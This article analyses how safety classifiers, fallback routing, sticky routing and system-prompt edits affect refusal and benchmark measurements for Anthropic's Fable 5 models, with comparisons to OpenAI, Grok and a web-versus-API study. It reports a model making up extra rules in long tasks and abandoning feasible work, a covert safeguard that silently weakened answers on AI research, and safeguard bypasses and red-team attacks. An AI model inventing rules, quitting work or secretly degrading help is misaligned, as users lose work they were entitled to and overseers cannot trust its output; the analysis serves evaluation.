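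At launch, Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which is using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly, so it accepted safeguards that it considered too broad. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model because it had not had time to build anything more precise.

A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 a harmless question, "What is protein?", on 10 June and got an answer from the older model. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier within days without announcing it, or the question may have been close to the classifier's threshold and something else in the conversation triggered it. Running one prompt once on each day can't show which explanation is right, but running a set of such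 prompts repeatedly could have.

Anthropic's test of harmless requests could not have detected this problem, because the company ran it without the production classifiers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.59% with the claude.ai system prompt. Despite these low rates, the public product blocked almost every question about biology.

Some of the evidence for the strength of the launch safeguards came from testing them with a different model. SC Media reported that two outside firms, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, attacked Fable's safeguards as applied to Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test can find weaknesses in the classifiers, but they may catch a different share of attacks on Fable.

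### The July cybersecurity classifier

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

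In Anthropic's testing, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop that technique, so the high rate shows that the repair worked. The rate can't be used to estimate how well the classifier handles unreported techniques or how often it blocks harmful cybersecurity requests in general.

The repair also made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which are on Anthropic's list of benign uses. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but did not publish a measurement of it. If an evaluator had run 1,000 ordinary programming prompts through the live product on 10 June and again on 2 July, the block rate would probably have gone up, even though the model identifier was the same on both dates. An evaluator who didn't know about the new classifier might have concluded that Anthropic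 had altered the model.

Anthropic's announcement mentions one outside comparison of the old and new safeguards, by researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. They tested both and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement doesn't give catch rates, describe the prompts or mention harmless requests. Because the praise covers both versions, it doesn't show whether the new classifier was stronger than the old one, or by how much.

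CAISI's involvement still adds some credibility, because CAISI is part of the government that had just restricted the model and had less reason than Anthropic to be generous. But Anthropic's announcement gives CAISI's judgement in a single sentence that Anthropic wrote. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government access to new safeguards for independent testing. It did not promise that anyone would publish the results.

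### The August biology classifier

The August revision instead loosened the biology restrictions. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons, and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug development. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

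It isn't clear what the 85% is measured against. Anthropic compares the change with the launch, when it blocked almost all biology queries. If the test used the launch classifier and a typical mix of biology questions, about 15% of those questions would still have triggered a fallback in August. If Anthropic had already loosened the classifier by July, as the protein question suggests, and used that version as its baseline, the remaining share would be lower. The mix of questions matters too. People who had learned that Fable 5 would not discuss biology may have stopped asking, in which case a sample of recent traffic would underrepresent the everyday questions people wanted to ask.

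Anthropic's post is dated Friday 7 August, but The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says the company announced the classifier change on Thursday. Neither gives the hour when the new classifier began handling traffic, so an evaluator who tested Fable 5 that week would have to infer from the results which classifier had been running.

A pooled figure such as 85% also conceals differences between surfaces, because the effect on total fallbacks depends on the share that concern biology. If that share is b on one surface, and nothing else changes, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks reduces the total there by 0.85 × b. If biology caused 80% of fallbacks in a web chat and 10% in a coding tool, the total would fall by 68% in the chat and by 8.5% in the coding tool. Most programmers would hardly notice the revision, while a nurse using the chat would see far fewer fallbacks.

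If a provider publishes how much total fallbacks fell on each surface, the same equation can be reversed to find biology's earlier share there by dividing the fall by 0.85. This is reliable only if biology fallbacks fell by about the same proportion on every surface. They might not have, since chat users ask about symptoms while API users may be processing research papers, which the revised classifier still often blocks.

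Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower margin. Its diagram shows the edge of the blocked region moving towards the harmful side, and its text says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Both probably contributed. Separating their effects would require the catch rates for harmful and dual-use prompts before and after the change, but Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on them.

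In July, Anthropic quantified the added protection against one technique but not the resulting increase in blocked harmless requests. Its August announcement quantified the harmless requests that users regained but not any loss of protection. A table like the one above needs both figures, so neither announcement gives enough information to add its revision.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the weights, the cybersecurity classifier and the rules about what the classifier should block on the same day. Press reports gave a reduction of about 60% but differed on what was reduced and for whom. MacRumors (2026) wrote that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per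 session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* referred simply to a 60% reduction in false positives.

A reduction in interventions differs from a reduction in false positives because interventions include blocks that Anthropic wants, such as those on penetration testing. If half of a security team's blocks are false positives, cutting those false positives by 60% reduces the team's interventions by only 30%. The product also matters, so a figure for Claude Code is of little use to a user of claude.ai.

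The rule change makes the figure harder to interpret. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers had often blocked. Suppose the old system blocked 1,000 legitimate requests, half for these searches and half for ordinary programming. If the new system allows all the searches and still blocks 400 of the programming requests, blocks on legitimate work fall by 60%, but mistaken blocks on ordinary programming fall by only 20%. The rest of the drop comes from Anthropic's decision to permit the searches, which benefits users but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

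The system card's definition of false positives excludes intended blocks, so whether the blocked searches count depends on which rules the evaluator applies. Many of them would not have counted under the old rules, so by those rules false positives in the example fall from 500 with the old system to 400 with the new one. Under the new rules, they fall from 1,000 to 400.

This definition also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the system card, where Anthropic reports a wider safety margin and fewer false positives in the same paragraph. In June, it had used "false positives" for the harmless requests inside the margin. Blocks in the margin are plainly intended, so the September definition can exclude them, and a provider can then widen the margin without adding false positives. A better classifier could also produce both results, as in the bottom row of the safety margin table. Anthropic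 doesn't say what the margin is wider than, and it may have been comparing it with Opus 5's rather than Fable 5's.

The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", before the July classifier began to flag more harmless coding. The press accounts give no baseline date. As a hypothetical example, if harmless coding blocks stood at 100 at launch in June, rose to 150 in July and dropped to 60 in September, the September figure would be 40% below launch but 60% below what users had experienced the day before. The July increase was real, so a fall measured from July would partly be a reversal of that increase.

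According to Anthropic's system card, the company tested harmless coding by sampling cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Testing the models on the same sample is fairer than testing each on its own traffic. But people who expect a request to be blocked may phrase it differently or take it elsewhere, so their requests to Fable may differ from those they sent to Opus 4.8.

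This time Anthropic also tested protection. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the ceiling of Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 attempts to get help with an offensive task, and Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the tasks and the grading since its earlier reports, but it reran the older models on the new version, so the two models' results are comparable. These results make it less likely that false positives fell mainly at the expense of safety. But a test on which classifiers score at the ceiling can't detect a small loss of protection near the edge of what they block, which is where the rules had just changed.

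In September, Axios listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the improvements Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1. That figure almost certainly describes the August revision, because Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. A reader who credited it to the new model, or added it to the earlier cut, would count one change twice.

### Safeguards that users cannot see

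The hidden safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers about frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced it to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy, but a user who received a poor answer could not tell whether the policy was the reason.

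A Russian news report from November, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), lists the methods that Anthropic had considered or used: rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, and further tuning its parameters. Tuning the parameters seems to conflict with the guarantee that an identifier always refers to the same weights. Anthropic could reply that the underlying snapshot did not change and that any adjustment applied only to flagged requests. Even so, pinning the identifier would not have guaranteed that the same model answered those requests.

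Anthropic withdrew the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation the next day. Anthropic said that attackers who see a block learn that their wording failed and can try another, so a visible safeguard has to withstand this probing and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard doesn't reveal which wordings fail, so Anthropic argued that it could aim one more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false positives.

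This argument has some merit. Anthropic's automated attacker learns when a request has been blocked and can try another approach, which makes the test harder for the safeguard. If the attacker could not tell good answers from weakened ones, it would waste many of its attempts. Goldman also quotes the company's warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers, which is what one would expect if its argument is right.

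The critics objected to the secrecy, to the restriction itself, or to both. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the case that AI safety had been an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Understanding AI reported a worry that hidden limits would prevent academics from benchmarking the model.

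That last objection is the most damaging to Anthropic's case, because it undermines the claim that there are very few false positives. People who see that they were blocked can complain, and Anthropic can look for patterns in the complaints. A researcher with a legitimate project who receives a weakened answer will probably blame the model or the prompt. Nobody outside the company can then check the false positive rate, and the company loses one way to find its mistakes.

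The 0.03% estimate doesn't settle the matter either. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, about three would be affected, too few for almost any test to detect. But the affected requests were concentrated in one line of work. According to the November report, under 0.1% of organisations were affected, and a laboratory among them could have had a large share of its answers weakened.

Counting refusals would miss answers that the safeguard silently weakened, so evaluators would have to grade the quality of answers on tasks with known solutions. Even then, they could easily miss a small group of affected tasks. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80% to 50% on one task in twenty, the average score would drop by only 1.5 percentage points. Evaluators would have to report scores on AI development tasks separately and compare them with scores on similar programming tasks that the safeguard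 left alone.

Once the safeguard became visible, flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. An evaluator with a set of prompts about training large models would have found few blocks on 9 June and many after the change took effect. The measured block rate would have risen because Anthropic had become more honest with users, perhaps without any loss of useful help.

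The change came too quickly for anyone to collect much evidence. Anthropic said visible fallbacks would begin that week and suspended the model that Friday. An outside evaluator would have had about two days to test the hidden version and at most two more to test its replacement.

The dispute returned in late November, after the release of Fable 5.2. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, describes complaints from several developers, one of whom claimed that Claude tried to spoil AI research at every stage. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or was degrading its answers about AI research at runtime. He again called June's hidden safeguard a mistake. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that he explained other complaints by saying Claude sometimes makes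 up extra rules for itself in long tasks and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. Arbus called this overcaution and said it also occurred in Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work.

Some of Anthropic's test results fit that explanation. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. According to the Russian report, the Mythos 5.2 system card records that the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty open-ended research sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the model's instructions and the software around it reduced these early stops. Many of them would not appear in a count of refusals, since a model can abandon a task without declining it.

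The developers' evidence was weak in places. Some had asked Claude why it had behaved that way and taken its apology as a confession. Drew Breunig, the founder of the startup Cmpnd, objected that this proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice. But he also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people who work at the forefront of AI. After June, a developer who gets an unfinished result from Claude has to consider whether a hidden safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused it, and can't rule out the safeguard by looking at the answer.

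Anthropic now uses training to limit Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research. It says the change limits particular skills that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, and should not affect ordinary programming or traditional machine-learning research. Because the model itself lacks some of the skill, no classifier fires and the user sees no notice. An evaluator could look for the effect by giving Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same research tasks, although overcaution would also lower the newer model's scores. Any limit found this way would remain unchanged for as long as the identifier exists, whereas Anthropic switched off the June safeguard within two days.

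## When a blocked request is answered by another model

Fallback makes the live product harder to test because a test then partly measures a second model, which has its own training and classifiers. Anthropic's developer documentation is the main source for how fallback works, and the company has revised both the documentation and the mechanism since June.

### Inside a single API call

API developers turn on *server-side fallback* by adding a setting called "fallbacks" to a request. Suppose a developer sends a request to Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic describes these steps:

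1. A safety classifier blocks the request on Fable 5.
2. The API runs the same request on Opus 4.8, within the same call.
3. The developer receives one response, with Opus 4.8 in the field that names the model.
4. A marker in the response records the handoff. It gives the model that declined, the model that took over and the policy category of the block, such as "cyber".
5. A usage list records each attempt and its tokens. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 wrote no tokens and Opus 4.8 wrote 264.

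A request falls back to another model only when a classifier blocks it. If Fable 5 writes a refusal itself, the user gets that refusal and the request isn't passed to another model. Anyone who reads only the answers will therefore miss many of the classifier blocks but still see the model's own refusals.

Opus 4.8 may also decline, and if the developer has named no further model, the API returns Opus 4.8's refusal. The usage list still shows a fallback attempt, so an evaluator also has to check the stop reason before counting the response as an answer. If Opus 4.8 has reached its rate limit, the API skips it and returns Fable 5's refusal. An evaluator who sends thousands of prompts at once could therefore record more refusals than one who sends the same prompts slowly, even with the same classifiers.

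Server-side fallback is not available for batch jobs or for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Customers of Amazon's cloud service Bedrock also have to retry refused requests themselves, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. An evaluator who moves a test from direct requests to a cheaper batch job will get refusals in place of the fallback answers.

### Blocks before and during an answer

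If the classifier fires before Fable 5 has written anything, the handoff marker comes first and Opus 4.8 writes the whole answer. If it fires mid-answer, the result depends on whether the developer has asked for streaming, in which the text arrives as the model writes it.

With streaming, the user has already seen part of Fable 5's answer by the time it is blocked. The API leaves that part in place, inserts the marker and has Opus 4.8 continue the answer. Opus 4.8 receives the text that Fable 5 wrote but not its reasoning or tool calls. The first event in the stream, sent before the block, names Fable 5, so software that takes the model's name from that event will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5, including the part Opus 4.8 wrote.

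Without streaming, the API drops Fable 5's partial text, and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it. The response looks the same as if the classifier had fired at the start, except that the usage list still shows the tokens Fable 5 wrote.

Whether streaming is on can change a test result. Suppose Fable 5 writes 300 words of harmless background about a toxin before the classifier fires. With streaming, a grader reads those 300 words followed by whatever Opus 4.8 adds. Without streaming, the grader reads only Opus 4.8's response, which may be a refusal. Opus 4.8 might also be more likely to finish an answer than to start one. An evaluator who switches streaming on or off between two tests can't assume the results are comparable.

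### A named model or Anthropic's default

Developers can name up to three fallback models from a short list of permitted ones, and the API tries them in order. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, while Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8. Naming a fallback model pins the weights that answer blocked requests but not the classifiers around that model, so a request that Opus 4.8 answers this month could go through a revised classifier next month.

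The alternative is to set fallbacks to "default". The API then chooses a model based on the model requested and the category of the block. Anthropic maintains this routing on its own servers and does not publish it for each model in the API's list of models. Developers don't have to update their software when Anthropic's recommendations change, but an evaluator who later resends an identical blocked request may get an answer from a different model.

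Anthropic has already changed the routing for biology once. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's apps sent blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* said these requests would go to Opus 5 instead. In Anthropic's internal measurements, Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on an organic chemistry task and 7.7 points higher on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. A chemist whose question Fable 5 blocked in both June and August probably got a better answer in August, even though Fable 5's weights had not changed.

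At first the API was less exposed to such changes, because in June Anthropic offered developers only the named list. It later added the "default" setting, which meant API results could shift in the same way.

Two Anthropic help pages explain where blocked requests go in the company's apps: *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

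| Requested model | Cybersecurity block | Biology block | Block on frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model, not specified |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No such safeguard |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same routes for cybersecurity and biology on the newest model. If a user tries to make Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 write out its internal reasoning, the classifier blocks the request and no other model answers. The API's default routing has no recommended model for that category either. These blocks and the rate limits are exceptions to Anthropic's statement at the launch of Opus 5 that, with automatic fallbacks on, API requests "always route to the best available model".

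A published score can also depend on which model answers blocked requests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, labelled its June results for Fable 5 "Opus 4.8 as fallback model", so readers can tell which other model contributed. For the newer model, its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* uses the label "Default Fallback", which identifies only a setting. If Anthropic changed which model answers blocked questions under that setting, a rerun could produce a different score with the same label.

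### Sticky routing

After a conversation has fallen back to another model, the API may send later turns to that same model for about an hour without trying Fable 5 first. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*. It saves developers from paying for an attempt that the classifiers would predictably block again.

The API identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the text of the conversation so far. It shares the record across the organisation that holds the account. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so Fable 5 may run again at any time. A turn that goes straight to the fallback model carries no handoff marker, because no model declined it. Such a turn can be identified by the name of the answering model and by the usage list, which has an entry for the fallback model and none for Fable 5.

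This affects any test that runs over several turns. Imagine 100 five-turn conversations in which the classifier blocks the second turn in 30 conversations and nothing else. If sticky routing works every time, Opus 4.8 answers the last four turns of each of those 30 conversations, which is 120 turns, or 24% of the total. An evaluator who counts handoff markers finds 30 blocks in 500 turns, or 6%. But Fable 5 ran on only 410 of the turns, so the classifier blocked 7.3% of the turns it could have blocked.

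The gap matters most for tests in which an attacker starts with innocent requests and asks for a little more each time. After the first block, the remaining turns test Opus 4.8. Whether it complies or refuses on turn five, the result doesn't show whether Fable 5's safeguards would have held there. The evaluator also never learns whether Fable 5 would have answered harmless follow-up questions.

Repeated trials can go wrong too. Evaluators often run one prompt many times, because a classifier may block a prompt near its threshold on some runs and not on others. Anthropic doesn't say how much of a conversation the hash covers. Trials that branch from the same opening turns share a prefix, and identical single prompts may also count as the same conversation. If they do, the first block can determine the results of later trials.

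Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of blocking a prompt, and an evaluator runs the prompt ten times within an hour. If the trials were independent, Fable 5 would answer seven on average. With perfect sticky routing, it answers only until the first block, so the expected number of its answers is 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.3. An evaluator who treats every answer from another model as a block would report a block rate of about 77% instead of 30%. An evaluator who counts handoff markers would find at most one in the ten trials and report about 10%.

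Over many prompts of this kind, an evaluator can use the usage list to recover the true block rate by dividing the total number of blocks by the number of times Fable 5 actually ran. In the ten trials, Fable 5 runs about 3.24 times on average and the classifier blocks it 0.97 times, which gives 30%. Leaving fallbacks off for repeated trials is simpler, since sticky routing applies only to requests that include the setting. Waiting an hour between trials should also work, provided no colleague in the same organisation runs the same prompts in the meantime.

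In June, sticky routing applied only to non-streaming requests, but by November it also applied to streaming ones. A streamed multi-turn test run in June would have tried Fable 5 again on every turn. The same test could now skip Fable 5 for most of a conversation, which would raise the share of answers from Opus even if the classifiers blocked the same requests as before.

The same behaviour is visible in Anthropic's apps, where the model picker stays on Opus after a fallback until the user changes it. A user who switches back to Fable may set off the classifier again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

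### Three refusal rates from one set of responses

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 borderline biology questions to Fable 5 with fallback on. Fable 5 answers 50 and refuses 10 in its own text. The classifier blocks the other 40, and Opus 5 answers them all.

| How the evaluator scores a fallback answer | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| As a refusal | (10 + 40) / 100 | 50% |
| As compliance | 10 / 100 | 10% |
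| Separately, outside the total | 10 / 60 | 17%, plus 40 fallback answers |

All three figures correctly describe the same responses. The first is the block rate. The second measures how often the user gets no help. The third measures how often Fable 5 itself refuses questions that got past the classifier, and it is informative only if the evaluator reports the 40 fallback answers alongside it.

The second rate is the most sensitive to a change in routing. If the blocked questions had gone to Opus 4.8, and it had refused eight of them, the user would have gone without an answer 18 times instead of 10. The first rate would still be 50% and the third 17%, because both depend only on what happened with Fable 5. An evaluator who scored fallback answers as compliance in June and again in August could therefore report a fall in refusals caused entirely by the change of fallback model.

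For plainly harmful requests, none of the three is enough. In its August post on the biology classifier, Anthropic explained that it uses fallback in biology because Opus 5 is less capable there and so can give less help to someone with bad intentions. A harmful answer from Opus 5 may be less dangerous, but an evaluator who scores it as a refusal removes a harmful answer from the results. Scoring every answer from Opus 5 as compliance would wrongly count safe general information, so someone has to grade what the second model wrote.

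Independent testers measuring Fable 5's capabilities also had to decide how to score answers from the fallback model, and they chose differently. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index and counted those answers towards Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published two sets of scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 got 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when answers from Opus 4.8 counted and 55.56% when Vals AI scored every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 had contributed about 38 of the 93 points, and without them Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

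The effect is small where blocks are rare. On Vals AI's overall index, the same scoring change lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many subjects can hide a very large effect in one of them. For the next model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work: 85.02% if tasks completed with fallback count as successes, and 79.03% if they count as failures. Fallback occurred on 23 of the 267 tasks. The scores differ by 16 tasks, so Opus models helped complete 16 of the 23, and the other seven failed under either method.

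On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, testers separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group, 17.6% for the second, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 was involved in about 15% of tasks, but the same article puts the share that Fable 5 refused at about 35%. The two shares may count different things, which is a good reason to publish the raw number of fallbacks. Testers had to check the logs to find the fallbacks because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each one in a separate log event and not in the answer.

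### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has also passed flagged requests to other models, but its practice has varied more between products and dates.

| Product and date of the documentation | What happens to a flagged request | What the user or caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, June 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers | The answering model, in API request logs and a notice in the command-line tool |
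| Codex with GPT-5.6, late June 2026 | An extra check runs, then the answer continues or stops | A notice, with an offer to retry on a faster model |
| API with specialist cybersecurity models, November 2026 | An error, or temporary loss of access | An error code, "cyber_policy" |
| ChatGPT, sensitive conversations, September 2025 | Another model answers that message | Which model is active, if the user asks |

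The first row is the closest to Anthropic's fallback. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity in Codex, the company's coding agent, and route high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. The checks applied mostly to whole accounts, and OpenAI planned to replace most of them with checks on single requests. Until then, a harmless prompt could be sent to GPT-5.2 because of what the same account had sent earlier. An evaluator who ran harmful prompts before harmless ones might therefore have tested two different models.

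With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved towards letting the user decide whether to switch models. In late June, it told users that a request needing additional checks would take longer, and that they could retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this check. It promised that the check would not switch models silently. If the answer failed the check, the user saw the message "This content can't be shown". By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned retrying on Luna. Under this arrangement, a flagged request gets an answer from the requested model or no answer, unless the user picks another model, so evaluators are less likely to attribute an answer to the wrong model.

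Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, API callers whose requests to its specialist cybersecurity models are blocked get no substitute answer. They receive an error, sometimes after a streamed answer has begun, or temporarily lose access to the model. OpenAI also notes there that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. With both companies, then, API callers and app users get different results. Of the two, only OpenAI returns blocks as errors, so a script that discards errors as technical failures would also discard OpenAI's blocks.

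OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, because OpenAI's tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI chose the second model to answer with more care, whereas Anthropic chooses a fallback model that can do less harm.

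In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (Willison, 2025). The Decoder criticised the lack of notice and reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" behind some of the answers. Anyone who tested ChatGPT's responses to distress that month without asking which model was active could easily have attributed them to the wrong one. Unlike Anthropic's sticky routing, a switch for single messages could also mix answers from the two models throughout a conversation.

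OpenAI soon changed the destination here too. By October, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), sensitive messages went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI wanted to give those users a helpful answer more quickly. The same message in the same chat could therefore have been answered by a reasoning model in September and by a faster model a few weeks later.

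OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) emphasizes training and *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult when it detects a serious risk. The post does not mention rerouting, so it is unclear whether the router still runs. Like sticky routing, the summaries complicate repeated trials. A tester who runs one self-harm scenario several times on the same account may get more cautious answers on later runs because ChatGPT can use notes from earlier ones.

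## System prompts, product surfaces and account rules

Retraining a classifier took Anthropic several weeks, but a provider can edit a system prompt as quickly as any other text. The model processes the prompt with every request, so a new sentence can almost immediately change what the model refuses, while its weights and identifier stay the same. The edit affects only the surfaces that use that prompt, which is one reason the same model can refuse different requests in a web chat and through an API.

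### How a prompt edit changes refusals

Developers train models to follow the system prompt, so an instruction such as "do not rate racial theories" makes the model more likely to refuse requests on that subject without affecting most other requests.

In the notation of the block-rate formula, the chance of a model refusal depends on the system prompt s as well as the user's prompt x. If the provider replaces s_old with s_new, and the classifiers behave as before, the block rate changes by the average of

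(r(x, s_new) − r(x, s_old))(1 − c(x)).

The earlier formula for a revised classifier applies here with the roles reversed, so the classifier can mask the effect of a prompt edit. A prompt edit can't change the block rate for requests that the classifier always blocks. When Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, Anthropic could have rewritten all the biology instructions in the claude.ai prompt, and a test of biology questions on the live product would have shown hardly any change.

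In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports safety issues, some of them in child safety, that it "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". It planned to address them when training future models. Until then, the fix applied only to claude.ai, so a developer who called Fable 5 through the API without a system prompt still got the original behaviour, except for whatever the classifiers caught.

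In Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, the claude.ai prompt removed about 85% of the harmful responses from Fable 5 and 91% from Fable 5.1. The web chat therefore depended more on its prompt with Fable 5.1, and would lose more protection with that model than with Fable 5 if Anthropic dropped the relevant instructions.

A system prompt can also set off a classifier. Anthropic blocks requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning, and its documentation warns that the words that trigger a block may be in a system prompt or a tool description. The documentation's examples include a scratchpad section that the model fills in before it answers and a "reasoning" field in structured output, both of which evaluators often use. An evaluator who put such a template around 1,000 harmless questions might record many blocks caused by the template rather than the questions. The evaluator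 could identify the cause from the policy category in each refusal, but not from a count of empty answers.

### A sudden change in Grok

Outsiders can sometimes see that a deployed system has changed but not which part changed. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several companies' models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas from evolutionary biology and ended with the unsupported claim that migration erodes an ethnic group's genetic interests.

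On the web, xAI's Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92 between 27 October and 3 November 2025, but its scores between 8 and 11 November were all between 70 and 75. Its average score through the API was 24.8 in both periods. xAI documented no new version, but on 7 November its founder, Elon Musk, reposted a message that cited internal sources about an update to Grok's system prompts.

The timing points to a prompt edit, and the steady API scores suggest that the weights behind the API stayed the same. But xAI could also have started sending web users to a different model. Later that month, Scarso and colleagues tested a faster variant, Grok 4 Fast, through the API, and it gave a score of 70 in all 20 runs. The web chat's new scores were much closer to 70 than to any score Grok 4 gave through the API. Scarso and colleagues say they don't know why the change happened. They describe it as overnight,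 but their test dates only place it within a gap of about five days.

This change affected credibility scores, but the same kind of change could affect refusals just as quickly. An evaluator who tested only the API that November would have reported no change.

### Web chat against API

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of refusals on the two surfaces. They sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each company's web chat and once through its API. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and a mixed group that included violence and drugs. One researcher in California collected all 400 responses in a single week of October 2025. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified 18% of each model's web responses as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API responses and 13% of GPT-5's.

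These percentages are weak evidence that the surfaces differ. GPT-4o compared the two responses to each statement and judged which was more moderated, so the figures are probably shares of pairs. If so, Gemini's web response was more moderated in 18 pairs and its API response in nine. If the surfaces were the same, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in eight. A split at least as uneven as ChatGPT's 18 to 13 would occur almost half the time.

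GPT-4o also agreed with the human annotators on only about half the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.18 for Gemini and 0.15 for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5, the second AI judge, scored 0.24 and 0.04.

Stronger evidence comes from a small classifier that Lipphardt and colleagues had trained to recognise moderated text. It classified each response separately and labelled 82% of web responses and 58% of API responses as moderated. With 200 responses from each surface, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the web figure is so high that the classifier must have counted much more as moderation than GPT-4o did. The web chats were probably more restrictive that week, but how much more is very uncertain.

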